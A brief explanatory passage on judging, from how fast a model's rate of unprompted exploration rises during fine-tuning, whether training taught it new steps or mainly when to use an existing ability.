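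A developer who can't inspect a model's neurons can still measure how quickly it learns. If the model explores without being prompted 12% of the time before training and 60% after a few dozen examples, it probably already had most of the ability and learned mainly when to use it. A slow rise over thousands of examples would be more consistent with learning new steps. For comparison, the developer would need to train the same model on an unfamiliar procedure at the same learning rate, and count only the steps the model carried out correctly.
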